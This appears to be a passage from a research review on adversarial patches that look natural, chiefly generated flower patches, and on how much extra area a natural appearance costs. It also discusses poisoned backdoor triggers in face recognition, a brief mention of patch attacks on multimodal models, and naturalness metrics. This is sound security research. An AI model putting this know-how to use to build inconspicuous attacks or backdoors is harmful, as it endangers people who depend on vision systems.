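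Godfrey and colleagues derive the formula from a linear model much like the toy model. With a separate limit on each value, the largest possible shift is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which grows in proportion to d. Setting ε = 0.5 and using weights of size 1 gives the free patch's 0.5k. If the formula held for patches, the maker of a disguised patch could make up for a smaller area with a proportionally larger ε. The maker of an unconstrained patch couldn't, because that patch can already use the full range of pixel values.

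The formula may not carry over well to patches. The values in the experiment were scattered at random across the image, while a patch is one solid block. The changes were small, each attack had to work on only one photograph, and any wrong answer counted as a success. Godfrey and colleagues point out that an attacker who chose the values carefully could probably do better than their random sets. The formula fits a generator's pictures even less well, because the pixels don't change in proportion to the latent numbers. The experiment supports the idea that fewer adjustable values make an attack harder, but its results can't be used to predict the area of a flower patch. Success fell sharply only when the attacker could change less than about 10% of the values, and the match with the 10% needed for flower patches is presumably a coincidence.

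*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) supports the same general idea by comparing attacks on the same kinds of picture at several image resolutions. On one dataset, the average squared change needed for a wrong answer was about 15 times smaller at a resolution of 400 than at 64, and about 26 times smaller for a targeted attack. These attacks could change every pixel, so the results don't show how a patch should look.

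### Two measurements of the cost

Brown and colleagues tested how much a disguise weakens a patch by making one look like a tie-dye peace sign. Karmon and colleagues estimated from Brown's graphs that the disguised patch had to cover about 35% of the image to succeed about as often as an undisguised patch covering 10%, which is 3.5 times the area and nearly twice the width.

Brown and colleagues themselves describe the result more favourably, writing that a disguised patch can "retain much of its power". Both descriptions can be right because, once a patch is fairly large, success rises slowly with area, as it did for MohajerAnsari and colleagues' detector patches. A disguise may therefore reduce success only modestly at a fixed area, yet the patch would have to be much larger to regain the original success rate.

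The 35% is also approximate because, like the 10%, it is estimated from a graph, and because the peace-sign mask restricts the patch's outline as well as its colours. Brown and colleagues don't explain whether the area includes the gaps in the sign. Tie-dye is also a busy, colourful pattern that can probably be changed a good deal and still look like tie-dye, so a plainer picture might have needed a larger patch.

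In *MVPatch*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2023) made patches that hide people from object detectors, varying only how closely the patch had to resemble a chosen picture. They minimised the detectors' confidence plus λ times the squared distance between the patch and the picture, with further terms for smoothness and for colours that a screen can show. A larger λ forces a closer resemblance. They trained each patch on five YOLO detectors together and tested it on those and three others. Their naturalness score is 100 for the picture itself and 0 for plain grey or random noise.

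The table gives the detectors' remaining accuracy (mean average precision), averaged over all eight. A higher figure means a weaker patch.

| Patch | Naturalness score | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 0 | 74.05% |
| The chosen picture, unaltered | 100 | 65.70% |
| λ = 0 (no resemblance required) | Not given | 25.35% |
| λ = 1 | 35.59 | 32.30% |
| λ = 2 | 68.14 | 33.98% |
| λ = 2.5 | 76.08 | 36.63% |
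| λ = 3 | 81.01 | 39.69% |

Zhou and colleagues stress the rise from 32.30% to 39.69% between λ = 1 and λ = 3 and call it a trade-off between naturalness and attack performance. The loss of attack strength looks larger when measured against the patch that didn't have to resemble anything. That patch lowered accuracy by 40 points compared with the unaltered picture, and the most natural one lowered it by 26. The natural appearance therefore reduced the effect by about a third at the same patch size.

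The individual figures are imprecise. Accuracy doesn't rise steadily with λ, and two other patches made at λ = 2.5 left average accuracies of 32.2% and 35.2% instead of 36.63%. The choice of picture, or chance, can therefore shift accuracy by several points, when the whole rise between λ = 1 and λ = 3 is 7 points. Zhou and colleagues also didn't vary the size of the patch along with λ, so their results don't show how much extra area would make up for the lost attack strength.

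In front of a real camera, natural-looking patches worked better than a noise-like one, reversing the order found on digital images. Zhou and colleagues had volunteers hold patches against their chests at various angles, one to four metres from the camera, and counted how often the attack on YOLOv2 succeeded. Their two natural-looking patches succeeded in 22.6% and 26.3% of photographs, compared with 13.6% for AdvPatch, an older noise-like patch by other researchers, and 5.0% for an ordinary picture. AdvPatch had been far stronger on digital images, where the same detector's accuracy was 4.7% against it and 30 to 32% against two natural-looking patches made at λ = 2.5. The camera test compares patches made by different methods, so it doesn't isolate the effect of appearance. Isolating it would have required testing the λ = 0 patch on camera as well.

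*PhysPatch* (2025) also found this trade-off in attacks on models that take both images and text, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Allowing larger pixel changes or enlarging the patch raised the success rate but made the images look worse. For patches meant to be invisible, *IAP* reports that a heavier penalty on visible changes slightly lowered success.

### Why backdoor triggers avoid most of the cost

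An attacker who can plant a backdoor can train the model to respond to a chosen picture instead of finding one that it already responds to. In the toy example, this attacker changes the weights instead of the patch. If training sets all the weights under the patch to +1, a uniform patch of 10 pixels shifts the total by 5, as much as a free patch does.

Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) tested this with face recognition in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*. They photographed ten volunteers with and without seven everyday objects, including sunglasses, a bandana, stickers and earrings. They then added photographs of people wearing one of the objects to the training data and labelled them all as the same target person. When these photographs made up a quarter of the data, six of the seven objects led the model to name the target in at least 94% of test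 photographs, except that white tape reached only 81% on one network. The earrings reached only 58 to 85%, depending on the network.

Position mattered more than the choice of object. On one network, the earrings succeeded 99% of the time on the face and 69% off it. Sunglasses fell from 99% to 81% and the bandana from 98% to 72%. Wenger and colleagues attribute this to the network's reliance on the centre of the face. Their training procedure may also have contributed, because it adjusted only the last two layers of a network already trained to recognise faces. A trigger therefore still had to appear where the unchanged earlier layers picked up useful information.

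They doubt that the earrings failed because of their size, since two temporary tattoos of similar size worked well. But they never varied size on its own, so the experiment doesn't show how small a trigger can be. A planted trigger also has to look much as it did in training. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) found that backdoors became far less effective when the trigger's position or appearance changed.

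A clean model, one that nobody has tampered with, can have similar weaknesses by chance. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoors, describes adversarial patches that affect a clean model the way a planted trigger affects a poisoned one. It calls clean models that have such patches "natural vulnerabilities". Doan and colleagues searched clean models for a weakness of this kind that a picture of a flower could set off.

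## Where the ten percent and two percent figures come from

The 10% and 2% figures come from two different attacks in the same paper, which Doan and colleagues posted in November 2021 and *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* published in 2022. In the first attack, they search for a picture of a flower that already fools the model, which gives the 10% figure. In the second, they reach 2% by retraining the network that generates the flowers and no longer requiring its output to look like a flower.

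They start by observing that classifiers also go wrong on some unaltered photographs, so some natural pictures should work as adversarial patches without added noise. Nobody can search through all possible small pictures, so they search only those that one generator can produce.

### How the search for a flower works

The generator here turns a latent vector of 128 numbers into a picture. It is half of a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks trained against each other. The other network, the discriminator, learns to score real photographs and generated pictures differently, while the generator learns to make pictures that score like real ones. Doan and colleagues trained both networks on 945 flower photographs that a web crawler collected from Google Images. The classifier under attack is not used at this stage, so the generator learns only to make pictures that look like flowers.

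The attack then repeats four steps:

1. It draws a random latent vector, and the generator turns it into a flower.
2. It cuts away the background around the flower and pastes the flower into the lower right corner of a batch of photographs.
3. It runs the classifier on these images and follows the gradient back through the classifier and the generator to the latent vector. It then changes each of the 128 numbers by 0.01 in the direction that makes the attack stronger.
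4. After 20 such changes, it checks how many photographs in the batch the flower fools. If there are enough, it tests the flower on a validation set and stops if the flower passes. Otherwise it starts again with a new latent vector.

"Stronger" here means a lower value of

L = ℓ(target) − λ · ℓ(source), where ℓ(y) = −log Pr(y | x')

The source is the photograph's correct class, and λ sets the weight on suppressing it. If λ is 1, the softmax sums cancel and −L equals M(target | x') − M(source | x'), the difference in scores that Karmon and colleagues maximise for their noise patches. The two attacks therefore have nearly the same aim and differ mainly in what they adjust to reach it.

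The search never changes the generator, so every candidate is an image that the generator could have produced without any attack. The patches therefore still look like flowers, and most people in a survey by Doan and colleagues judged them natural.

The search stays close to its starting point. Twenty changes of 0.01 shift each latent number by at most 0.2, while the numbers are drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The whole latent vector moves by at most 0.2 · √128, or about 2.3, while two random latent vectors are typically about 16 apart. The final flower is therefore probably similar to the random one at the start. (The published pseudocode, read literally, allows only one change before each restart, presumably because of a layout error.) Either small changes to a flower can greatly alter its effect on the classifier, or the attack relies on many restarts.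 Doan and colleagues don't report how many restarts they needed. They chose the step size and the number of steps by rule of thumb to keep the amount of computation manageable, so a longer search might find effective flowers that theirs missed, including smaller ones.

### What flowers covering 10% to 20% achieved

Doan and colleagues used 100 ImageNet photographs to find their flower patches, then tested them on larger sets. The patches covered 10% to 20% of the image. An attack counted as successful only if the model predicted the chosen target class.

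| Target class | Network | 100 photographs used to find the flower | 1,000 photographs | 50,000 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custard apple | VGG-16 | 96% | 93.6% | 94.14% |
| Artichoke | Inception v3 | 94% | 93.6% | 94.51% |
| Pineapple | WideResNet50 | 96% | 95.1% | 94.21% |
| Conch | WideResNet50 | 97% | 94.6% | 95.13% |

The last column covers the whole ImageNet validation set, so these four flowers are almost certainly universal. It is less clear how well a flower works for a typical target. Doan and colleagues write that they chose targets at random, but they present these four as examples from a larger number they found. Three of the four targets are fruits or vegetables, a small part of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and an artichoke is itself a flower bud. A flower presumably raises the scores of such classes to begin with. The choice of target matters a great deal for noise patches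 and may matter even more for flowers.

Flower patches can also work for less similar targets. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, one flower made a classifier label images as "car" up to 90.12% of the time. In face recognition, a flower covering 20% of the image made the model identify people as Barack Obama in up to 97.28% of cases. The other four flowers shown for this task reached between 85.95% and 94.07%. Doan and colleagues also printed flowers on an ordinary printer and filmed them with an iPhone 6S. More than 90% of the frames fooled the model, with targets that included a cockerel and a vase. They don't report how much of the frame the printed flowers covered, so these tests don't show how small a patch can be.

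Moving the conch flower made little difference. The search had placed it only in the lower right corner, but in eight other places the flower succeeded on between 91.76% and 96.52% of the 50,000 photographs. Doan and colleagues first suggest that a move can help because the flower may then cover the main object, but later argue that the steady rates rule out covering as the explanation. The results fit the later argument better, because in the centre, where the main object usually is, the flower succeeded on 94.56% of photographs, less often than in three of the four corners.

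They contrast this with noise patches, but the ones that Karmon and colleagues found to fail after a one-pixel shift were made for a single image and position. Karmon and colleagues also made transferable patches, which, when their values were unrestricted, gave the target at least 90% confidence in 83% of positions on average. Those patches were trained at random positions, unlike the flower. The flower's tolerance of new positions may therefore be an advantage of natural-looking patches, but a fair test would need a noise patch trained only in one corner.

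### Ordinary flowers barely fool the model

A large flower in the corner could cause errors just by covering part of the photograph, or because the model tends to make errors when any flower is present. To check this, Doan and colleagues took 256 real flowers from the generator's training photographs and pasted them into the lower right corner, where they covered about 20% of the image. On 100 photographs, the model's error rate was 24.62% with a flower, 22.72% with a patch of a single random colour, and 22% with no patch. On 1,000 photographs, the flowers had a larger effect, with an error rate of 30.49%, compared with 24.85% for plain colours and 21.1% for no patch.

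These errors include every wrong answer, so the rate for any one target must be much lower. Effective flowers are evidently rare, and most of the success comes from the search.

The reported spread can't support Doan and colleagues' further conclusion that no single flower does much better than the others. They base it on a standard deviation of 0.305 percentage points across flowers, each tested on 100 photographs. Each flower's error rate is therefore a whole number of percent, and whole numbers that average 24.62 must have a standard deviation of at least 0.49. The 0.305 may instead be the uncertainty of the average over 256 flowers, in which case the standard deviation across flowers was about 5 points. That spread is still far too small for an ordinary flower to come near 94%, but it would mean that some flowers are noticeably better starting points than others.

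The control also used photographs of real flowers, while the attack used generated images. If the generator leaves faint artefacts in its flowers and the model reacts to them, this control wouldn't detect that. Flowers generated without any search would have been a closer comparison.

### Flowers on an unfamiliar network

Doan and colleagues also tested flowers on networks other than the one used to find them, this time counting any wrong answer as a success. A flower found on WideResNet50, the most accurate of six networks, fooled the other five on 63% to 78% of 100 images. A flower found on SqueezeNet, the least accurate, fooled the other five on only 36% to 51%. These rates include images that the networks would get wrong without a patch. SqueezeNet misclassifies about 42% of unpatched ImageNet photographs, so its 77% error rate with the WideResNet50 flower overstates the flower's effect.

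Doan's doctoral thesis, *Towards Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2022), suggests that such flowers exploit limitations of the training photographs that all the networks share, and that a more accurate network captures these limitations better. The results broadly fit this: averaged over the other five networks, success falls from about 72% for the WideResNet50 flower to 45% for the SqueezeNet one, and the four flowers in between follow almost the same order as the accuracy of their networks. But the tests used only one flower per network and none of them was targeted, so they don't show that a flower covering 10% can make an unfamiliar network give a chosen answer.

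### What happens when the patch no longer has to be a flower

In the second attack, Doan and colleagues start with the trained flower generator and keep the same loss. They draw a new latent vector each time and use the gradient to adjust the generator's weights instead of the latent vector. The loss has no term for looking like a flower. They train until a patch from a newly drawn latent vector reaches the required success rate on the validation set. The retrained generator then turns different latent vectors into different adversarial patches.

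They tested patches covering 2% of the image on Inception v3, using 100 random photographs and the same 14 target classes as Karmon and colleagues. The table compares the averages over all 14 targets with Karmon and colleagues' published results for displayable noise patches.

| Measure of success at 2% | Noise patches of Karmon and colleagues | Retrained generator |
|---|---|---|
| Target ranked first | 74.1% | 98.1% |
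| Target ranked first with at least 90% confidence | 28.3% | 72.9% |

Doan and colleagues mislabel the upper row as confidence below 0.9. If that label were right, the two rates for their own patches would add up to 171%. The 74.1% is the rate at which the target ranked first, at any confidence level. They also write that their 2% patches "easily achieve 100%" success on 100 photographs. The average is 98.1%, so this can be true of some of the 14 targets but not all.

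Karmon and colleagues also let each pixel take any displayable value, so the improvement over the older patches comes from a better search. The stopping point probably mattered. Karmon and colleagues stopped training after 30 confident successes in a row, while Doan and colleagues continued until the patch passed a validation test. Adjusting a whole network instead of separate pixels may also make good patches easier to find.

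The comparison isn't exact, because the two groups used different photographs and perhaps different image sizes. Karmon and colleagues put patches of 1,764 pixels on images larger than 224 by 224. Doan and colleagues give 224 by 224 as the input size for ImageNet, and 2% of that is about 1,000 pixels. If Doan and colleagues used the same size for Inception v3, their patches did better with fewer pixels, though the model also had less detail to work with in the rest of the picture.

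*Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* credits the flowers with a threefold advantage over noise patches. That figure seems to come from this comparison. The only numbers that fit are 72.9% and 28.3%, a ratio of 2.6, and they belong to the retrained generator, so the result is not an example of a natural-looking patch outperforming a noise patch.

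### How success changes with size

Doan and colleagues plotted attack success against patch size for four kinds of patch on VGG-16: their flower patch, their patch from the retrained generator, and two toaster patches from Brown and colleagues, one plain noise and one disguised. The flower did about as well as the noise patch and much better than the disguised one. The retrained generator's patch reached nearly 100% success when covering about 5% of the image, well above the noise patch at that size.

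The text and tables give no success rate for flowers that cover less than 10% of the image. Doan and colleagues write only that the flower is highly effective when it covers more than 10%, and that keeping a high success rate with smaller patches means giving up some of the natural appearance. Success must therefore drop somewhere below 10%, but this description would fit a success rate of either 80% or 20% at 8% of the image. Doan repeats the passage in the thesis without adding any numbers.

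The comparison with the noise patch gives a rough idea of how the flower performed at smaller sizes. If the flower kept pace with the noise patch over the whole range, it must also have been well short of 100% when it covered 5% of the image. In that case, the drop in effectiveness at sizes below 10% isn't specific to flowers, since noise made by the older method became less effective too.

*Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018), a paper on defences, had already used the same two sizes for two kinds of noise patch. It tested Inception v3 against the patches of Karmon and colleagues at about 2% of the image and the toaster patch of Brown and colleagues at about 10%. A fivefold difference in area can therefore arise even when neither patch has to look natural.

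The flower seems to need barely more area than the noise patch of Brown and colleagues, whereas their disguised patch needed an estimated 3.5 times as much. However, Brown and colleagues trained their patches to work at random positions, angles and scales, while the search for flowers used a single corner. The description of the size comparison doesn't specify whether the noise patch was retrained under the flower's easier conditions. If it wasn't, the comparison favored the flower, and looking natural may require more extra area than the curves suggest.

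### Whether the fivefold gap measures the cost of looking natural

In their closing remarks on future work, Doan and colleagues state that a patch that keeps its natural appearance has to be "approximately from 10% of the input image", and that trading away the natural features allows 2%. They leave "reducing the size of the trigger whilst maintaining naturalistic features" to others. Put side by side like this, the two figures look like the result of a single experiment in which only the appearance changed. Several other things changed as well:

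| | Flower, about 10% | Retrained generator, 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Network | VGG-16 for the size curve | Inception v3 |
| What the search adjusts | 128 latent numbers | All the generator's weights |
| When the search stops | 20 small steps, then a new start | When the patch passes validation |
| Targets | A few examples | Average over 14 classes |
| Test images | Up to 50,000 | 100 |
| Reported success | 94.1% to 95.1% for flowers of 10% to 20% | 98.1%, or 72.9% with high confidence |

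Part of the gap could come from the difference between networks. Doan and colleagues tested both attacks on VGG-16, and in their text the flower covers about 10% of the image and the retrained generator's patch about 5%, a factor of two in area or 1.4 in width. The true factor on VGG-16 could be larger, because the retrained generator's success rate was already close to 100% at 5%, and a smaller patch could presumably have succeeded often enough. But they give no result in their text for the retrained generator on VGG-16 at 2%, so the full factor of five comes from comparing attacks on two different networks.

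The difference in search effort is probably more important. Retraining the generator gives the attacker far more freedom over the pixels, which a natural appearance is supposed to restrict. It also replaces a short search near a random starting point with one that runs until it succeeds. The improvement over Karmon and colleagues at 2% shows how much a better search can gain when the patch size and permitted appearance stay the same. These experiments don't show how much a flower would gain from a similar effort.

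It is also unclear whether the percentages measure the patch itself or the square around it. In one test on CIFAR-10, Doan and colleagues give the size of a flower as 11 by 11 pixels, which is the size of the square. If they measured the 10% in the same way, a round flower covered less than 8% of the image. The pseudocode for the second attack also cuts away the background, so the 2% may be too high for the same reason. If both figures are too high, correcting them would change the ratio between them less than the figures themselves.

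The two attacks are also extremes, since one leaves the generator unchanged and the other lets it change with no constraint to keep producing flowers. Doan and colleagues didn't try anything in between, such as retraining the generator with a penalty for images that look less like flowers. They describe the smaller patches as sacrificing "some of the naturalism", but they left those patches out of their survey of viewers, so they didn't measure how much was lost. A patch covering 5% might still pass for a flower at a glance.

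What the experiments do establish is an upper limit for each kind of patch. Let s(flower) be the smallest area at which some flower works and s(free) the smallest at which some unconstrained patch works. Then, roughly,

s(flower) ≤ 10% and s(free) ≤ 2%

On the same network and under the same conditions, s(free) also can't be larger than s(flower). None of this shows that flower patches must be larger than s(free). If a search at 5% failed, a longer search, or a generator trained on more than 945 photographs, might still find a flower that works. The ratio could also be larger than five, if better searches find smaller unconstrained patches while the smallest flowers stay at 10%.

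To measure how much extra area a natural appearance requires, a researcher would have to hold the network, targets, position and search effort constant and test flower patches at several sizes between 2% and 10%. Gradually retraining the generator to produce less realistic patches would show how much smaller they could be at each step, but only if there is a reliable way to score how natural they look.

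## How naturalness is measured

To find out how much a natural appearance weakens an attack, researchers need to measure both how often each patch succeeds and how natural it looks. There is no agreed way to measure naturalness, and many researchers don't try. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 48 papers on physical attacks and found 20 that presented the attack as natural or stealthy. Eleven of the 20 reported no experiment to support this claim, and only five involved human viewers.

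### Surveys of viewers

Doan and colleagues ran two surveys with 250 participants each. In the first, participants saw nine patches in random order and voted for every one that looked natural to them. Three were flower patches, three were by Brown and colleagues, and three were by Karmon and colleagues. The flower patches received votes from 90.0% of participants, those by Brown and colleagues from 12.0%, and those by Karmon and colleagues from 0.4%. The second survey mixed three flower patches with three photographs of real flowers. The patches scored 89.6% and the photographs 97.2%.

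The generated flowers did equally well in both surveys, so their high score in the first probably doesn't come from the contrast with noise. In the second survey, participants withheld their vote from the generated flowers 10.4% of the time and from the real ones 2.8% of the time. With 250 voters, this small difference is unlikely to be chance, but a single unconvincing flower could account for it. If two of the three generated flowers had matched the photographs, the third would have scored about 74%.

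For *Patch of Invisibility*, which attacks person detectors, 40 people rated how natural nine patches looked from 1 to 7, using a definition of a natural image as a realistic depiction of the world, with genuine lighting and structure. The researchers converted the average ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. Their own patches, made with a generator, averaged 72.3, and those from an earlier generator-based attack averaged 59.6. The paper reports an average of 14.6 for patches from an older attack that adjusts pixels directly, but the three scores printed for them average 14.0.

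These scores are probably relative to the nine patches in the survey. One patch scored 100 and another 0, which on an absolute scale would mean that all 40 people gave the first a 7 and the second a 1. More likely, the researchers set the best-rated patch to 100 and the worst-rated to 0. If so, the 72.3 can't be compared with the 90.0% for flowers, and it is hard to tell how natural the best patch looked, since none of the nine pictures was a real photograph. The ranking of the two generator-based attacks is also uncertain, because the earlier one's three patches scored 25, 54 and 100, a much wider spread than the 13 points between the two averages.

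Kazoom and colleagues call a patch realistic if at least eight out of ten people judge that it blends naturally into the scene. With so few judges, the result depends heavily on who is chosen. For example, a patch that 70% of all people would accept has about a 38% chance of passing. A patch that eight judges accept also gets the same label as one that all ten accept. Kazoom and colleagues tested attack success at five patch sizes, from 8 by 8 to 128 by 128 pixels, but don't report the judges' verdicts at each size.

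The survey questions also differ, with some about the picture alone and others about how it fits the scene. In the *IAP* survey, viewers instead had to pick out the altered image in a pair, and they did so only 4.2% of the time for its blended patches.

The main problem with the 10% and 2% figures is that Doan and colleagues showed each patch outside any scene. *Patch of Invisibility* did the same, and neither paper gives the size at which viewers saw the patches. A square patch covering 2% of a 224 by 224 pixel image is less than a centimetre wide on many computer screens. If a survey enlarges it, viewers may notice blocks or blurred edges that they would miss in the scene, and if the survey uses a sharper version, they see detail that never reaches the model. In either case, the votes don't show whether people would accept the patch at the size that fools the model.

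### What automatic scores compare

Because surveys take time and money, many researchers use a formula instead. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two sets of pictures, such as generated flowers and real ones. The Inception network converts each picture into a list of numbers, its features, and the formula compares how these are distributed in the two sets. For a single feature, the distance is

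(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

where μ is the average of the feature in each set and σ its standard deviation. The full version covers all features together and takes account of how they vary with each other. A low FID means that the generator produces roughly the right mixture of flowers. It can't rate an individual patch, though an attacker needs only one.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares a picture with a reference picture, one small window at a time. Apart from two small constants that prevent division by zero, the score for a window is

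[2μₓμᵧ / (μₓ² + μᵧ²)] · [2σₓᵧ / (σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

Here μ is the average brightness of the window in each picture, σ² is the variance of the brightness, and σₓᵧ is the covariance between the pictures. The first factor falls if one window is brighter than the other, and the second falls if their light and dark areas don't line up. Identical pictures score 1. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) also needs a reference, but it compares the features a neural network computes from the two pictures. Its designers fitted the weights to people's judgements of which of two distorted copies looked closer to the original. A lower LPIPS means a closer match.

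Both scores, like the naturalness score of Zhou and colleagues, compare a patch with a chosen picture. This suits a disguised patch, which is meant to resemble that picture, but a flower patch has no particular picture to match. A natural-looking flower would score badly against a photograph of another flower with differently shaped petals.

Using the unpatched scene as the reference creates another problem, because the score then mostly rewards small patches. Suppose a patch covers a share a of the image, the average SSIM inside it is s, and the rest of the image is unchanged. Ignoring the windows that cross the patch's edge, the average for the whole image is

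1 − a(1 − s)

A noise patch covering 2% of the image scores 0.98 even if s is 0, while a flower covering 10% scores 0.95 if s is 0.5. The noise patch gets the better score although nobody would take it for an ordinary object.

*Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025), an attack that makes traffic signs look damaged, uses such a score instead of human ratings in its trade-off curve. As the researchers strengthened the damage, the success rate rose and the SSIM between the altered and the clean sign fell. They also had 32 people rate how natural the signs looked, but left those ratings out of the curve. The curve tracks the strength of the alteration and contains no information about its area.

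Other scores need no reference because they come from models trained on people's ratings or on captions. *Hidden in Plain Sight* uses CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, to score patches in attacks on robots. The researchers inserted eight patches per method into the same ten scenes and scored the resulting 80 crops, with crops of the unpatched scenes for comparison. Unlike the surveys of isolated patches, these scores take the surroundings into account, but they again come from a neural network.

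### How well the scores agree with people

Li and colleagues built a dataset called PAN (Physical Attack Naturalness) to test automatic scores against human ratings. In a driving simulator, they rendered a car with five kinds of adversarial pattern, with ordinary decorative paint, and with no added pattern. They varied the background, lighting, viewing angle and distance, producing 2,688 images. Their 126 participants looked at each image for 2.5 seconds while an eye tracker recorded their gaze, then rated its naturalness from 1 to 5. The most natural attack averaged 2.77, but even the unaltered car averaged only 3.93, so an attack's rating is hard to interpret without the rating of a harmless object in the same setting.

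The cars also looked more natural from farther away and in brighter light, and a change in viewing conditions could raise the rating by up to 35%. The UPC attack looked more natural than the AdvCam attack overall but less natural at 10 metres, so a survey that uses only one view can rank attacks wrongly.

The table gives the rank correlation between each automatic score and the human ratings. The correlation is 1 if the score orders the images as people do, 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite. ResNet-50, HyperIQA and DPA are models that rate an image without comparing it to a reference image. Li and colleagues designed DPA for this dataset.

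| Score | Simulated scenes, before training on PAN | Simulated scenes, after training on PAN | Real photographs, after training on PAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 0.46 | No training needed | 0.36 |
| LPIPS | 0.11 | 0.10 | −0.27 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| HyperIQA | 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| DPA | Not tested | 0.75 | 0.43 |

SSIM correlated with people's judgments better than any other ready-made score, but only moderately. LPIPS was of little use. Its correlation is hard to interpret because a lower LPIPS means greater similarity, and Li and colleagues don't state whether they reversed the sign. But the correlation is positive for simulated scenes and negative for photographs, so whichever sign they used, LPIPS must have run contrary to people's judgments on one of them. Li and colleagues suspect that adversarial patterns distort the network features used to compute such scores.

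Training on the ratings helped far more than the design of the model. It raised the score of ResNet-50, an ordinary network, from 0.11 to 0.69, and DPA did only slightly better. Much of that gain disappeared on the 504 real photographs. A model trained on simulated cars would probably transfer even less well to flowers on a desk.

In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) tested automatic scores on attacks that recolour or redraw a whole photograph. Each of 346 participants rated 50 real and 50 altered photographs from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The researchers treated a difference of up to 0.2 points between the average ratings of real and altered photographs as negligible. All six attacks exceeded this limit, and even the most convincing one, AdvPP, scored 1.1 points below the real photographs.

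They also computed a Fréchet distance for each attack, using a newer network than Inception. They found that automatic scores ranked the attacks almost in reverse, and that the Fréchet distance ranked them exactly in reverse. The last column gives the number of altered images, estimated from each attack's success rate.

| Attack | Average human rating (higher is better) | Fréchet distance (lower is better) | Altered images |
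|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | −0.52 | 1,865 | About 240 |
| SemAdv | −1.06 | 1,329 | About 420 |
| ACA | −1.16 | 793 | About 1,270 |
| DiffAttack | −1.39 | 696 | About 1,340 |
| cAdv | −1.67 | 548 | About 910 |
| NCF | −1.69 | 147 | About 2,730 |

The number of images may explain much of this. A Fréchet distance tends to come out too high when one set is small, and the two attacks that people found most convincing had by far the fewest images. The kernel distance also compares sets, but its usual estimate avoids this bias. It ranked SemAdv and AdvPP best, as people did, but got the other four wrong. The result is therefore weaker evidence against set distances in general than it first appears, but it is still a reason not to use the Fréchet distance for patches, since most researchers present only a handful of patches.

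Scores for individual images did little better. Fazlija and colleagues tested 15 scores that compare an altered image with its original, and even the best, TOPIQ, rarely reached a correlation of 0.3 with the ratings. They also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rate the images on the same scale. It gave positive ratings to 96% of the real photographs, but negative ratings to only 29% of the AdvPP images. Newer models may do better, but checking this still requires a survey, which Fazlija and colleagues say costs about £215 per attack.

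### How shrinking a patch affects its appearance

Making a patch smaller has two opposite effects on whether it arouses suspicion. People are less likely to notice it, but there are fewer pixels in which to draw a convincing object, so those who do notice it may find it odder. The probability that a viewer becomes suspicious is

P(notices the patch) × P(finds it odd, having noticed it)

Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of viewers notice a flower covering 10% of the image, and 10% of those who notice it find it odd. Then 9% of all viewers become suspicious. If the flower covers 2% of the image, 50% notice it, and 30% of those find it odd, then 15% become suspicious. If it covers 0.5%, 10% notice it, and 70% of those find it odd, then 7% become suspicious. In this example, shrinking the flower from 10% to 2% of the image makes more viewers suspicious, but shrinking it further to 0.5% makes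 fewer suspicious.

Surveys of isolated patches can measure only the second probability, because everyone looks straight at the patch. None of the surveys described here varied how much of the image the patch covered. The closest is PAN, where attacks looked more natural from farther away. But distance shrinks the whole car along with its pattern, so the result doesn't show whether the pattern became harder to notice or looked less odd.

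The loss of detail also depends on where the viewer is. Someone watching the camera's images sees the flower in about as many pixels as the model does, but someone standing beside a printed flower can see every detail of the print. If the attacker made the print by enlarging a 32 by 32 pixel picture, its coarse blocks may be obvious up close even though the camera can't resolve them.

### An experiment that would measure the trade-off

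Keeping everything else the same, a researcher could make patches that cover, for example, 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 7% and 10% of the image. Each size would have four versions: one from Doan and colleagues' unchanged generator, one from their freely retrained generator, and two from generators retrained with a penalty for looking unlike a flower, one stronger and one weaker. Each of these 24 conditions would need several patches, because patches from the same method can differ a lot in how natural they look. Ordinary flowers from the unchanged generator, made without any search, would serve as a comparison at each size.

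Viewers would see the patch in a scene, at the size it has in the image that fools the model, and answer two questions in this order:

1. After a glance of two or three seconds, and without any mention of patches, did anything look out of place, and where?
2. With the patch now marked, what does it show, and how natural does it look there on a scale from 1 to 5?

Only a viewer's first answer to the first question is useful, because after that the viewer knows to look for something odd. The second question can be repeated with many images, but every session has to include ordinary flowers. In Fazlija and colleagues' study, real photographs scored an average of between 0.9 and 1.0 when shown alongside four of the attacks but only 0.59 alongside AdvPP, apparently because convincing fakes made people doubt the real pictures.

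About 200 independent answers per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 90% to 80% in the share of viewers who accept a patch, at the usual 5% significance level. Including the ordinary flowers, there are 30 conditions, so the second question needs about 6,000 answers, far fewer than the 34,600 ratings that Fazlija and colleagues collected. The first question needs a new viewer for every answer, so asking it only about the most natural patches and the ordinary flowers would still take 2,400 people for a few seconds each.

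A patch would count as natural if people rated it practically the same as ordinary flowers of the same size. Fazlija and colleagues use an equivalence test, which requires the data to rule out any difference larger than a margin chosen in advance. Finding no significant difference isn't enough to show that ratings are practically the same, because a small survey could miss a large difference.

The researcher would then plot success against naturalness, with one curve for each patch size. The point where a curve crosses 90% success shows the most natural appearance that the search could achieve at that size. Plotting area against naturalness for these points shows the trade-off between the two. One end of the line is the smallest patch that works with no restriction on its appearance, and the other is the smallest that people accept as readily as an ordinary flower. Dividing the second area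 by the first gives how many times larger a patch has to be to look natural, for that network, target and search method.

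## Later attempts to get more from a natural-looking patch

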